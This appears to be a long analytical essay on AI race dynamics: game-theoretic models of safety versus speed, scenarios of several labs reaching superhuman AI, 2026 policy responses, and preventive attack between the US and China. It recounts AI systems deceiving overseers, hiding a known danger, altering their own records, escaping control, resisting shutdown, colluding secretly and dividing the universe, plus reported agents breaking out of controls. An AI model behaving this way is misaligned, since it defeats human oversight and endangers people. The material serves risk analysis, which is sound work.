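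Developers can also lose business when their unsafe work is exposed. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models races in which customers may find out that a team ignored precautions and refuse its product. Cruise, the self-driving company that lost its license, is a rough example.

People may race even when they alone bear the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money at once, but built up a risk that fell only on the person who made them, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants' attitudes to risk didn't fully explain their choices, which also depended on their early choices, their opponent's behavior and the fear of falling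 behind. Someone playing for money in an experiment is very different from a laboratory with a board and lawyers, but the result suggests that making developers bear their own risk may not be enough to stop them from racing.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that can release an AI system now or test it privately first. In the model, a company that keeps a fifth of the benefits as profit, while its customers enjoy the rest, makes the socially best choice if it also pays for a fifth of the harm. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it would pay for all of the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

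That settles the matter for a monopolist, but two competitors may still release too early because the first one gains market share. The temptation grows when their systems are likely to share the same faults, because if one firm's system is safe, the other's probably is too, and the firm that waited has lost customers for nothing. But competition can also delay release in Choi and colleagues' model. When private tests reveal little, each firm may wait for the other to try its product on the public first, and both release later than would be best for them jointly.

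### Whether a developer would stop if its rival did

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that description, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The paper argues that supporters of racing overestimate the gains and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

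The disagreement depends on how likely a racing developer's AI is to be safe, as a small example shows. Suppose a developer values its own safe win at 100, a rival's safe win at 20, and a catastrophe at 0. If both developers are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects 60. If one races while the other stays careful, the racer is sure to win. If its AI is safe 90% of the time, it expects 90, so it does better by racing. If its AI is safe only half the time, it expects 50 and would rather stay careful, provided its rival does too.

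A developer may still race if it expects its rival to. If both racing leaves a 40% chance of a safe outcome, joining the race is worth 24, while letting the rival race alone, with a 50% chance of success, is worth only 10. Each developer will then do what it expects the other to do, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma and assurances can change the outcome. If both racing were safe only 10% of the time, joining would be worth 6, and a developer would do better to stand aside even if its rival raced.

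*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same pattern in a much richer game. Two firms can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Danger appears when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint isn't. If it is high, firms can sustain restraint but not an endless race. In between, they can sustain either. In one example from the middle range, two firms that start level would each get a payoff of 0.40 if both showed restraint and about 0.34 if both raced. But if its rival keeps racing no matter what, a firm with a small lead gets slightly less by slowing down than by racing, so neither firm wants to slow down first.

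More danger can therefore make firms more cautious, provided both believe in it. Faster progress in safety research and greater patience also make restraint easier to sustain. Firms that disagree about the danger might race even if the more worried ones are right, though Fudenberg and Koh don't model such a disagreement.

Information has a different effect here than in the 2013 model, because firms learn about each other's conduct as well as their capabilities. If a firm can hide its latest model for long enough, it can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. Over much of the range where firms could otherwise cooperate, restraint holds only if rivals notice and respond quickly.

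An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), makes trust a separate condition. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again, and it may suspect that its rival is a fanatic that will never stop. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops and knows the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or if trust is very low, they may never stop, and disaster becomes certain. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can backfire, because a firm that would quickly learn that its rival had stopped may wait for the rival to stop first.

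Knowing more about capabilities doesn't always increase danger either. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), model a race in which a slightly weaker competitor can still win. When capabilities are public, a competitor that is hopelessly behind may stop competing, but two that are nearly level may both slash safety. On balance, they find public information less risky than private information, except where a tiny advantage almost guarantees victory, as in the 2013 model, where the highest score always wins.

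*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if rival states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the laggard usually won't use a risky technology until it has caught up. A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy may use it earlier, so helping a weaker state close the gap with a bitter enemy could make matters worse.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine a bargain like the one behind the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't build bombs. The leader shares some discoveries, and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. When leading is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow.

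All of these models treat safety mainly as a cost. In 2019 Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued, as Narayanan and Kapoor later would, that customers, courts and regulators also give companies reasons to be safe. They saw the remaining shortfall in safety as a collective action problem that joint research, outside oversight and rewards for meeting shared standards could reduce. This is consistent with the models, because each of those measures changes a payoff.

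### Three laboratories or five

Splitting an industry into more companies could speed it up even if its total funding stayed the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, having more firms shifts a larger share of total resources to speed, which raises the risk once AGI arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. The paper's proposed remedies include mergers and, in some circumstances, a cautious public developer that joins the race.

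*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect with a model of three laboratories developing AI that goes from automating AI programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. The laboratories split their computing power between serving customers, safety research and making AI more capable. Reaching the final stage early improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe from any laboratory ruins them all. Gan takes the starting figures, an 18-month takeoff and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

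| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Each of the three laboratories hurries because it counts only a third of the danger it adds, since the other two bear the rest, and because it hopes to take the prize from the others. Without the prize contest, the risk would be only 12%. A fourth laboratory strengthens both incentives, because each laboratory bears a smaller share of the danger and has one more rival to beat. Gan assumes that extra laboratories add no physical danger at a given common pace, so the whole increase in the table comes from incentives. If each new laboratory does add danger, every laboratory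 may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate real risk. The 50% in the table is an input, because Gan chose the strength of the contest to make three racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common limit cuts it only to about 4%, and the contest explains less of the difference. Gan also assumes that each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months even if the laboratory has almost stopped improving its models, which seems doubtful because investors might not pay for that.

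Restraint by one laboratory helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three adopts the 0.06% limit alone, the others slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. When one of two laboratories slows slightly, the other always slows a little too. With more than two, the others slow only if the prize is large enough, and otherwise speed up. The prize required grows quickly with the number of laboratories.

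Open source removes the assumption of winner-takes-all competition. If every laboratory published each discovery at once, none could get ahead, and any research it did would speed up the whole field and raise the danger for itself as much as for the others. In Gan's model, the laboratories then slow to the pace of the common limit without any rule. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for spreading AI widely, but real releases come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read them too. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, so the result doesn't cover criminals who download an open model.

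### Pledges, pauses and calls for pacing in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so", as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal.

In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, and dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the rule s = ∆/e, in which a leader is only as safe as its lead allows. But a company in a coordination game, which would gladly stop if others did, could adopt the same policy, so the policy isn't evidence of which game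 Anthropic thinks it is in.

OpenAI's conduct seems to be evidence against the prediction that close competition leads developers to cut safety. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI announced a wider pause in September after another agent got around its controls. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests. Several rivals had models of similar ability at the time.

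The race models can explain these decisions because they allow a developer to keep some precautions even with a rival close behind, and they predict more caution when part of the harm falls on the developer. A crude version in which competitors always cut safety to nothing can't explain them. OpenAI itself stood to suffer a good deal of harm, since an agent that attacks other companies invites lawsuits and investigations, and few businesses want to buy a model that exceeds its instructions. Testing the claim that competition lowers safety would require knowing how long OpenAI would have paused with no rivals, which nobody can observe. Nor can anyone measure enmity or say how large a lead any laboratory believes it has.

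In September Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing AI development enough for safety research and institutions to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to back the tools that pacing would require. They also cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms' profits. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to slow down if the other didn't.

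If the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, such endorsements are easy to make and change nothing, since each laboratory would like its rivals to slow down whatever it plans to do itself. If they are in the middle range, where either racing or restraint can last, the endorsements might help by convincing each that the others would stop. Laboratories would say the same thing in both cases, so the endorsements don't show which case holds. Better evidence would be a developer that kept up an expensive pause for months, over a danger that fell mostly on outsiders, while a close rival visibly continued.

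The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, asks for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan, writing in November, notes that the accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so in his model the race continues at the same pace. Even if audits led every laboratory to devote five times as much of its computing power to safety, the risk in the model would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because the laboratories would use some of the added safety to go faster. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audits. If companies shared them with one another, rivals would find it harder to build hidden leads, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as one of the main things that make restraint hard to sustain.

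## Several developers reaching superhuman AI at almost the same time

Most race models end in a single kind of disaster, but Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, expects a close race to make several kinds possible at once. His essay *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) describes his median scenario for an AI catastrophe, though he also thinks AI development could go very well. He had earlier expected something like Christiano's story, in which many systems pursue bad proxies, but with deceptive AI playing a larger part from early on.

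### Hobbhahn's powder keg

In his story, at least three developers are within six months of each other when AI becomes good enough to replace a laboratory's top researchers. Staff move between the companies and details of new training methods leak, so rivals copy each improvement within a few months. Superintelligence follows between six months and three years later, which gives people time to influence what happens but puts them under great pressure.

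The companies have also partly solved alignment. Their models behave well enough to be enormously useful, but nobody has a method that would reliably work on much more capable ones. The models sometimes deceive their users or try to switch off safeguards that get in their way, and developers get used to it. Hobbhahn imagines them explaining, "Yeah, they sometimes do that. But they are also really good at coding". Some of the failures kill people. Developers compare these deaths to accidents with self-driving cars, and Hobbhahn grants that they would be right about the early models, which do more good than harm. But they use the same reasoning to justify releasing each stronger model, until they reach one they can't control.

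This middling level of alignment makes many dangers possible at once. AI would give no country an advantage worth fighting over if nobody could trust it with any work, and no AI would try to take over if alignment worked at every level of ability. Hobbhahn lists five dangers that become serious at about the same time between these extremes: a war over AI, a malicious group that creates a pandemic, a company too powerful for any government to restrain, a country able to dominate the rest, and an AI that nobody controls.

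Nobody in this scenario has to be stupid or wicked for the race to happen. The companies need investors to pay for their next data centers, governments want growth, and generals fear that a rival power will get superintelligence first. Each party can say that someone else's racing left it no choice. The military has some say over the laboratories but hasn't taken charge of them, so it is unclear who is responsible for what.

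### Planning without knowing what will go wrong

Hobbhahn can't say which danger would come first, because that depends on accidents and hurried decisions. He compares the period to the tension of the Cold War combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War. In early 1914, a careful observer could have described Europe's alliances and arms programs but could not have predicted the assassination that would trigger the war.

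This makes it hard to know what to work on. Suppose each of the five dangers has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 41%. Eliminating one danger, such as war, would lower that only to 34%, while a measure that cut all five from 10% to 7% would lower it to 30%. One reader of the essay similarly argued that better coordination between the parties would be unusually valuable because so many of the dangers come from a lack of it.

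Hobbhahn recommends what he calls triage. If AI advances as fast as he expects, there won't be time to make the risk very low, and projects with no clear benefit within a year will probably come too late. He wants more people, though not everyone, to work this way as evidence for a fast timetable grows. Another reader suggested setting up emergency response teams in advance, and said funders had rejected a proposal for one that would have cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

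The essay's weakness is that almost any AI catastrophe would fit it. Its assumptions are easier to test than its ending, especially the assumptions that developers stay close in capability, that accidents don't provoke strong action, and that voters care more about other issues.

### Four patients and a new law

In its 2026 scenario of competing superhuman AIs, the AI Futures Project makes the definite choices that Hobbhahn avoids. Three American companies begin 2027 almost level, with NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs one month behind OpenBrain. The Chinese company DeepCent is more than six months behind, but closes much of the gap when Chinese hackers steal an OpenBrain model. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph then make their models more capable by having them reason in a form people can't read. Elaris finds that this makes cheating harder to catch, so it holds back and loses ground.

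By May the companies need revenue to pay for more computing power, and they release agents that can do much of the work of programmers and other remote staff. Unemployment jumps. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that controls its medication dispensers. Neuro-2 makes the code faster by removing a safety check that the hospitals rarely need, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. NeuroMorph's researchers discover from the model's records that it had recognized the danger and hadn't told the engineers. It wasn't trying to hurt anyone, but its training had rewarded fast code.

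People protest in several states, and NeuroMorph withdraws the model. Congress passes a law requiring developers to give the Department of Energy their best models for testing, and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of computing power it uses for safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris uses some of the resulting research to adopt the unreadable form of reasoning without the cheating it had seen before. Its new model, Elara-3, is mostly aligned.

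In one scenario, as in *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain spends only 3% of its computing power on safety, and its best model, Agent-4, is secretly working against it. When OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious, Agent-4 escapes the company's control, and copies of it end up running in China and later in other countries.

### An alliance of misaligned AIs

DeepCent tells its AI, Deep-1, to study Agent-4. Deep-1 is misaligned too, and the two agree to work together without telling their overseers. Each would betray the other if it could win alone. They cooperate because neither can, and because both expect American AI, which has far more computing power, to leave them powerless. They mix their copies throughout DeepCent's systems so that each continues to need the other. Deep-1 soon becomes much more capable, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

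In the United States, someone leaks the evidence against Agent-4 to a newspaper. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's records. The human experts can't be certain which AI is right. The government decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, orders OpenBrain to shut it down, and transfers most of the company's computing power to Elaris.

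Agent-4 then offers its services to other governments as protection from American domination. The United States counters by offering 15% of its AI computing power to countries that let inspectors into their data centers. More than a dozen countries, including India and Brazil, refuse the American offer and start using Agent-4, and some put it in charge of weapons. After an Iranian attack on an Elaris data center, Russia and China threaten nuclear war if American AI development continues. Elara-3 persuades American leaders to respond with restraint.

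### Three quarters of space

Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world. That chance will soon shrink because Elara-3 is improving faster, so they offer Elara-3 a deal: they will leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The White House agrees. Most other governments, including China's, know only about a public treaty on AI arms control.

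In the scenario, Elara-3 settles for a quarter of space despite being the stronger side because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, dislikes gambling with everything. Suppose people value a quarter of space at 100, all of it at only 105, and defeat at 0. With a 90% chance of victory, war is worth 94.5 to them before they count the dead, so the deal is better. The misaligned AIs value space in proportion to its size. War gives them a 10% chance of all of it, while the deal gives them 75% for certain. On these invented figures, a deal that gave people 80% of space would also be better than war for both sides. Elara-3 gets much less than that because its opponents are more willing to risk destruction.

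Either side might break the agreement once it got far enough ahead, which is a commitment problem. At first they respond by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and watching closely for hidden weapons and data centers. Meanwhile, the three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and the secret division of space. Factories spend most of a year making chips that can run only Consensus-1, and by the end of 2028 it is running on most of the world's AI chips.

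Consensus-1 is close to what Bostrom calls a singleton, so this multipolar world becomes unipolar within two years, by agreement rather than conquest. An American-led world government later replaces the governments that trusted Agent-4 and Deep-2. The scenario's author was surprised that his ending so closely resembled the more hopeful one in *AI 2027*. He had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He doesn't know whether that reflects something about the world or only the limits of his imagination. He also thinks the treaty could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and he had it hold largely because that was easier to work out.

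### How a close race changes the danger

The author thinks a close race has three main effects. The most obvious is more pressure to hurry, which leads companies to take computing power away from safety, as in the race models. This effect is small in his story because OpenBrain devotes only 3% of its computing power to alignment in *AI 2027* as well, and more competition can't reduce that by much.

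Close rivals also release powerful models earlier, because they need customers and investors. The author thinks this probably makes both loss of control and a power grab less likely. In *AI 2027*, outsiders know little about what the leading company has built. In this scenario, they have seen AI take jobs and cause deaths, so the public and the government take the evidence against Agent-4 more seriously. But this warning comes only after people have been harmed, and using a model reveals more about its abilities than its aims. The hospitals could see that Neuro-2 wrote fast code, but the evidence that it had known about the danger was only in NeuroMorph's records.

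Having several developers would also make the most capable AIs more varied, and the author is unsure whether that helps. Suppose each developer has a 30% chance of producing an aligned AI. With three independent developers, there is a 66% chance that at least one AI is aligned, so three developers are much safer than one if a single aligned AI can protect everyone. But there is also a 97% chance that at least one is misaligned, so if a single misaligned AI is enough to ruin everything, the world has only about a 3% chance of being safe. In practice, companies that copy one another's methods would tend to succeed or fail together, so three developers would differ less from one than these figures imply.

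### An experiment with too many changes

Compared with *AI 2027*, the scenario has more companies close to the lead, and its misaligned AI resists being shut down. Separating the effects of these two changes would take four stories, covering a large and a small lead, each with and without resistance. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has a larger lead and no resistance, and the new scenario has a small lead and resistance, but the other two stories are missing. People do worse in the new scenario than in the slowdown ending, but the cause could be Agent-4's resistance, and the extra competitors could have made things better or worse.

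The smaller changes add to the uncertainty. Slightly easier alignment and a more competent American government help people, while AI's greater ability to manipulate them hurts. The author is also more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and says this is part of the reason Elaris succeeds. A more pessimistic writer could keep the same three companies and have all of them fail at alignment. Elara-3 would then be a third misaligned party to the negotiations, and nobody would be bargaining for humanity.

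Daniel Kokotajlo finds the scenario "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", since it fits a geopolitical upheaval and a grand treaty into a few months. He suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that there might have been a third world war. He still takes the sequence seriously because similar things often happen in the tabletop exercises his team runs. He also admits that it was a flaw in *AI 2027* for Agent-4 to accept its shutdown without a fight. The scenario is therefore most useful for adding to *AI 2027* a worked example of how misaligned AIs might bargain with each other and with people, and much less useful for measuring the effect of having more developers.

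### Whether aligned AIs could restrain misaligned ones

An aligned AI has an advantage because its claims about itself are true. Agent-4 has to keep a false account consistent with everything investigators might find, while Elara-3 only has to cooperate with them. Honesty can also sustain itself, because a model that reports changes in its own behavior lets developers correct it before they build the next one. A stronger goal acquired in training could still override that honesty. Once people have identified the aligned AI, they can give it resources. Elaris ends up running more than 300,000 automated researchers to improve Elara-3, partly on OpenBrain's old computers. The misaligned AIs also have a weakness, since each might gain by exposing the other.

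However, causing harm is sometimes easier than preventing it, because an attacker needs only one undefended target while a defender has to protect every target. The author thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have succeeded by exploiting such weaknesses if Elara-3 had taken longer to overtake them. An aligned AI may also have to obey the law and ask permission. Agent-4 secretly helps criminals and then offers to help governments fight crime, which Elara-3 wouldn't consider doing without asking its overseers. Elara-3's concern for human life also weakens its position in the negotiations, because threats to kill people work better on an AI that cares about them.

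People also need to know which AI to support. The government tests isolated copies of the two AIs to prevent collusion, much as Drexler recommends, and the AIs don't collude. But each accuses the other, and officials who can't check the evidence themselves learn little from these accusations.

The outcome depends more on which side has more computing power than on how many aligned AIs exist. Elara-3 overcomes its initial disadvantage in capability because the government identifies it as probably trustworthy and has the authority to move a large share of the country's computers to it within weeks. If the only company to succeed at alignment were small and based in a country with little computing power, the same advantages in honesty and public support might help very little.

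### How much harm it takes to cause alarm

In the AI Futures scenario, four deaths are enough to change the law. Hobbhahn thinks even severe loss of life would look small beside the benefits of AI by then. A reader of his essay disagreed, arguing that dozens of deaths in a single incident would cause alarm, but noted that Germans and Italians reacted to nuclear accidents very differently from the French. A reader of the AI Futures scenario cited polls in which AI ranked as the least important issue, and guessed that an accident would have to kill about 10,000 people to prompt a response.

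The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 killed nobody, but by autumn AI had become a major political issue. In an October poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In another October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll from the November midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

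That counts against Hobbhahn's assumption that most voters would at first care more about other issues. His expectation that political pressure would be mostly about jobs was more accurate. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The exit poll asked about AI and data centers together, so it doesn't distinguish voters annoyed by electricity bills from voters afraid of losing control to machines.

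These polls also do not show that releasing models early makes the public more careful. In the scenario, a product on sale alarms people. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI was still testing, and the public learned of the attack because the companies disclosed it.

### Voluntary promises and unfinished laws

Congress was much slower than in the scenario. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Four months later the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill as introduced covers only systems that companies offer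 to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to the break-in that prompted it.

Senators from both parties also began work on a safety bill. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributes this largely to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which resembles the scenario's leaked memo but is slightly milder. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that month that there was no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

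The White House chose the voluntary accord described earlier. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), notes that voluntary commitments can gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. So an auditor's warning could matter in a later lawsuit, but the accord gives no official the power to stop a training run.

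The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, acted faster under existing law. Its investigation became public the day after the signing, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026). In October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each and ordered Anthropic executives to testify. By early November it had announced no legal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

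Infobae also reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, believes the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. In the scenario, officials likewise disagree about what the records prove. Ferguson's distinction is less reassuring than it sounds, because Neuro-2 was also carrying out a task people had given it when it removed the safety check.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the state wins, a developer would bear some of the cost of harm to outsiders,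 and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that kind of liability to end races to cut safety.

So far the public has reacted more strongly than Hobbhahn expected, while the law relies heavily on voluntary promises, much as he described. That may change, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised to make AI a priority. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, also hopes for agreement on catastrophic risks. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 30 in the House.

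The new Congress first meets in January, about six months after the Hugging Face attack. In the AI Futures scenario, nuclear threats follow the hospital deaths within six months. Six months is also Hobbhahn's shortest estimate of the time between AI that can replace top researchers and superintelligence.

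## The United States and China as two rivals, and the risk of preventive attack

Companies compete under laws that a government can enforce, but no authority can enforce laws on the United States and China, and both have nuclear weapons. Writers on strategy call a world with two such powers bipolar. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe an extreme version called "Hypercompetition", in which two or more actors have superintelligence they can control. They warn that this could lead to "hyperwar", a war that AI triggers or helps to fight. Their report came out of a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa, where about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed possible futures for AI.

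The AI systems in that scenario obey their governments, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger. War could also start earlier, when both governments expect superintelligence to determine which of them wins but neither has it yet.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

War destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over. If both can roughly foresee how a war would end, they should prefer a deal that gives each about what it would have won and spares them the damage. The political scientist James Fearon argued in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) that one reason states sometimes fail to reach such a deal is the commitment problem. A rising state can't credibly promise to treat its rival well later, so the rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. A fast takeoff would be a very large and rapid shift in power, and Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment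 Problem" (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately.

Suppose a state would keep 0.45 of what it values if power stayed level, but only 0.05 if its rival gained a decisive strategic advantage. Attacking now would leave it with 0.20, because the war would be ruinous but would stop the rival. If it thinks the rival has a probability p of gaining that advantage, it can expect to keep 0.45 − 0.40p by waiting. This is less than 0.20 when p is above 0.625, so the state would then attack.

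At p = 0.8, waiting is worth only 0.13. If the rival promised to leave the loser 0.15 instead of 0.05, and the other state believed it, the value of waiting would rise to 0.21, which would be enough to prevent the war. Both would gain, since the winner would lose much less by giving up a tenth of everything than by fighting a war. But the rival would have to keep the promise only after it had won, when it would no longer need to. Handing over territory or computer chips in advance may not help either, because a state with a decisive advantage could take them back.

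The threshold moves when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | The state acts if p is above |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.625 |
| A credible guarantee that the loser keeps 0.15 | 0.83 |
| A credible guarantee that the loser keeps 0.20 or more | never |
| Sabotage that stops the rival and leaves the state 0.35 | 0.25 |
| An attack that may fail, and so leaves only 0.10 on average | 0.875 |

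The state acts much sooner when it can choose the option that does it less harm, though that option is also less destructive. Doubt about the technology makes it less willing to attack. If the state sees only a 70% chance that winning the AI race would give its rival a decisive advantage, it attacks only when it thinks the rival is more than 89% likely to win. If it puts the chance of a decisive advantage below 62.5%, it never attacks.

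*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both built nuclear arsenals. The temptation to attack preventively is therefore real, but leaders can resist it even when they expect a dangerous rival to become much stronger.

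*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, applies this kind of reasoning to AGI and sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely. RAND's summary of their work, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, adds that uncertainty could lead leaders to attack because they can't rule out the worst, or to hold back because they don't want to start a war over a danger that may be distant or small. The example above covers only the second reaction, since it assumes that leaders weigh the odds calmly.

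### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In a strategy paper, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the United States and China from rushing to build superintelligence. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

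Hendrycks and colleagues start from the premise that a rush to build superintelligence threatens other states whether it ends in loss of control or in one state dominating the rest, even those with nuclear weapons. AI might, for example, locate missile submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defense good enough to stop any retaliation. They distinguish this "strategic monopoly" from a lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure but leave its nuclear deterrent intact.

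A rival that wants to stop the project first spies on the developer to learn what it is building and how far along it is. It can then interfere covertly, perhaps by corrupting training data so the model performs badly. If that fails, it can launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically strike the data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar escalation, with attacks on the supply of AI chips and the destruction of data centers among the most severe steps.

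Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to be fairly stable because sabotaging a huge AI project is much easier than completing one. A government that knows its rival can ruin the project has little reason to start. In the example above, easy sabotage lowers the threshold for action to 0.25, but it should also lead fewer governments to start projects that provoke it. Mutual deterrence would also slow both sides down, as *Against racing to AGI* points out.

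Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, though they say keeping it stable could require care. They recommend that governments make their escalation ladders clear to each other, put data centers far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate after an attack, and a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires a government to act beforehand, based on a forecast of what its rival is about to build. Most of the proposal's problems come from this difference.

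### Seeing the project in time

A large data center is hard to hide, but a better training method may leave no trace outside the laboratory. Suppose one large training run in twenty is a real bid for dominance that will succeed unless somebody stops it. Spies flag 90% of these bids, but they also flag 10% of ordinary runs. Out of 1,000 runs, they flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless runs, so a flagged run has only a 32% chance of being dangerous. That is too low to justify war in the example above but high enough to justify sabotage that risks little, even though about two thirds of the sabotaged runs would have been harmless.

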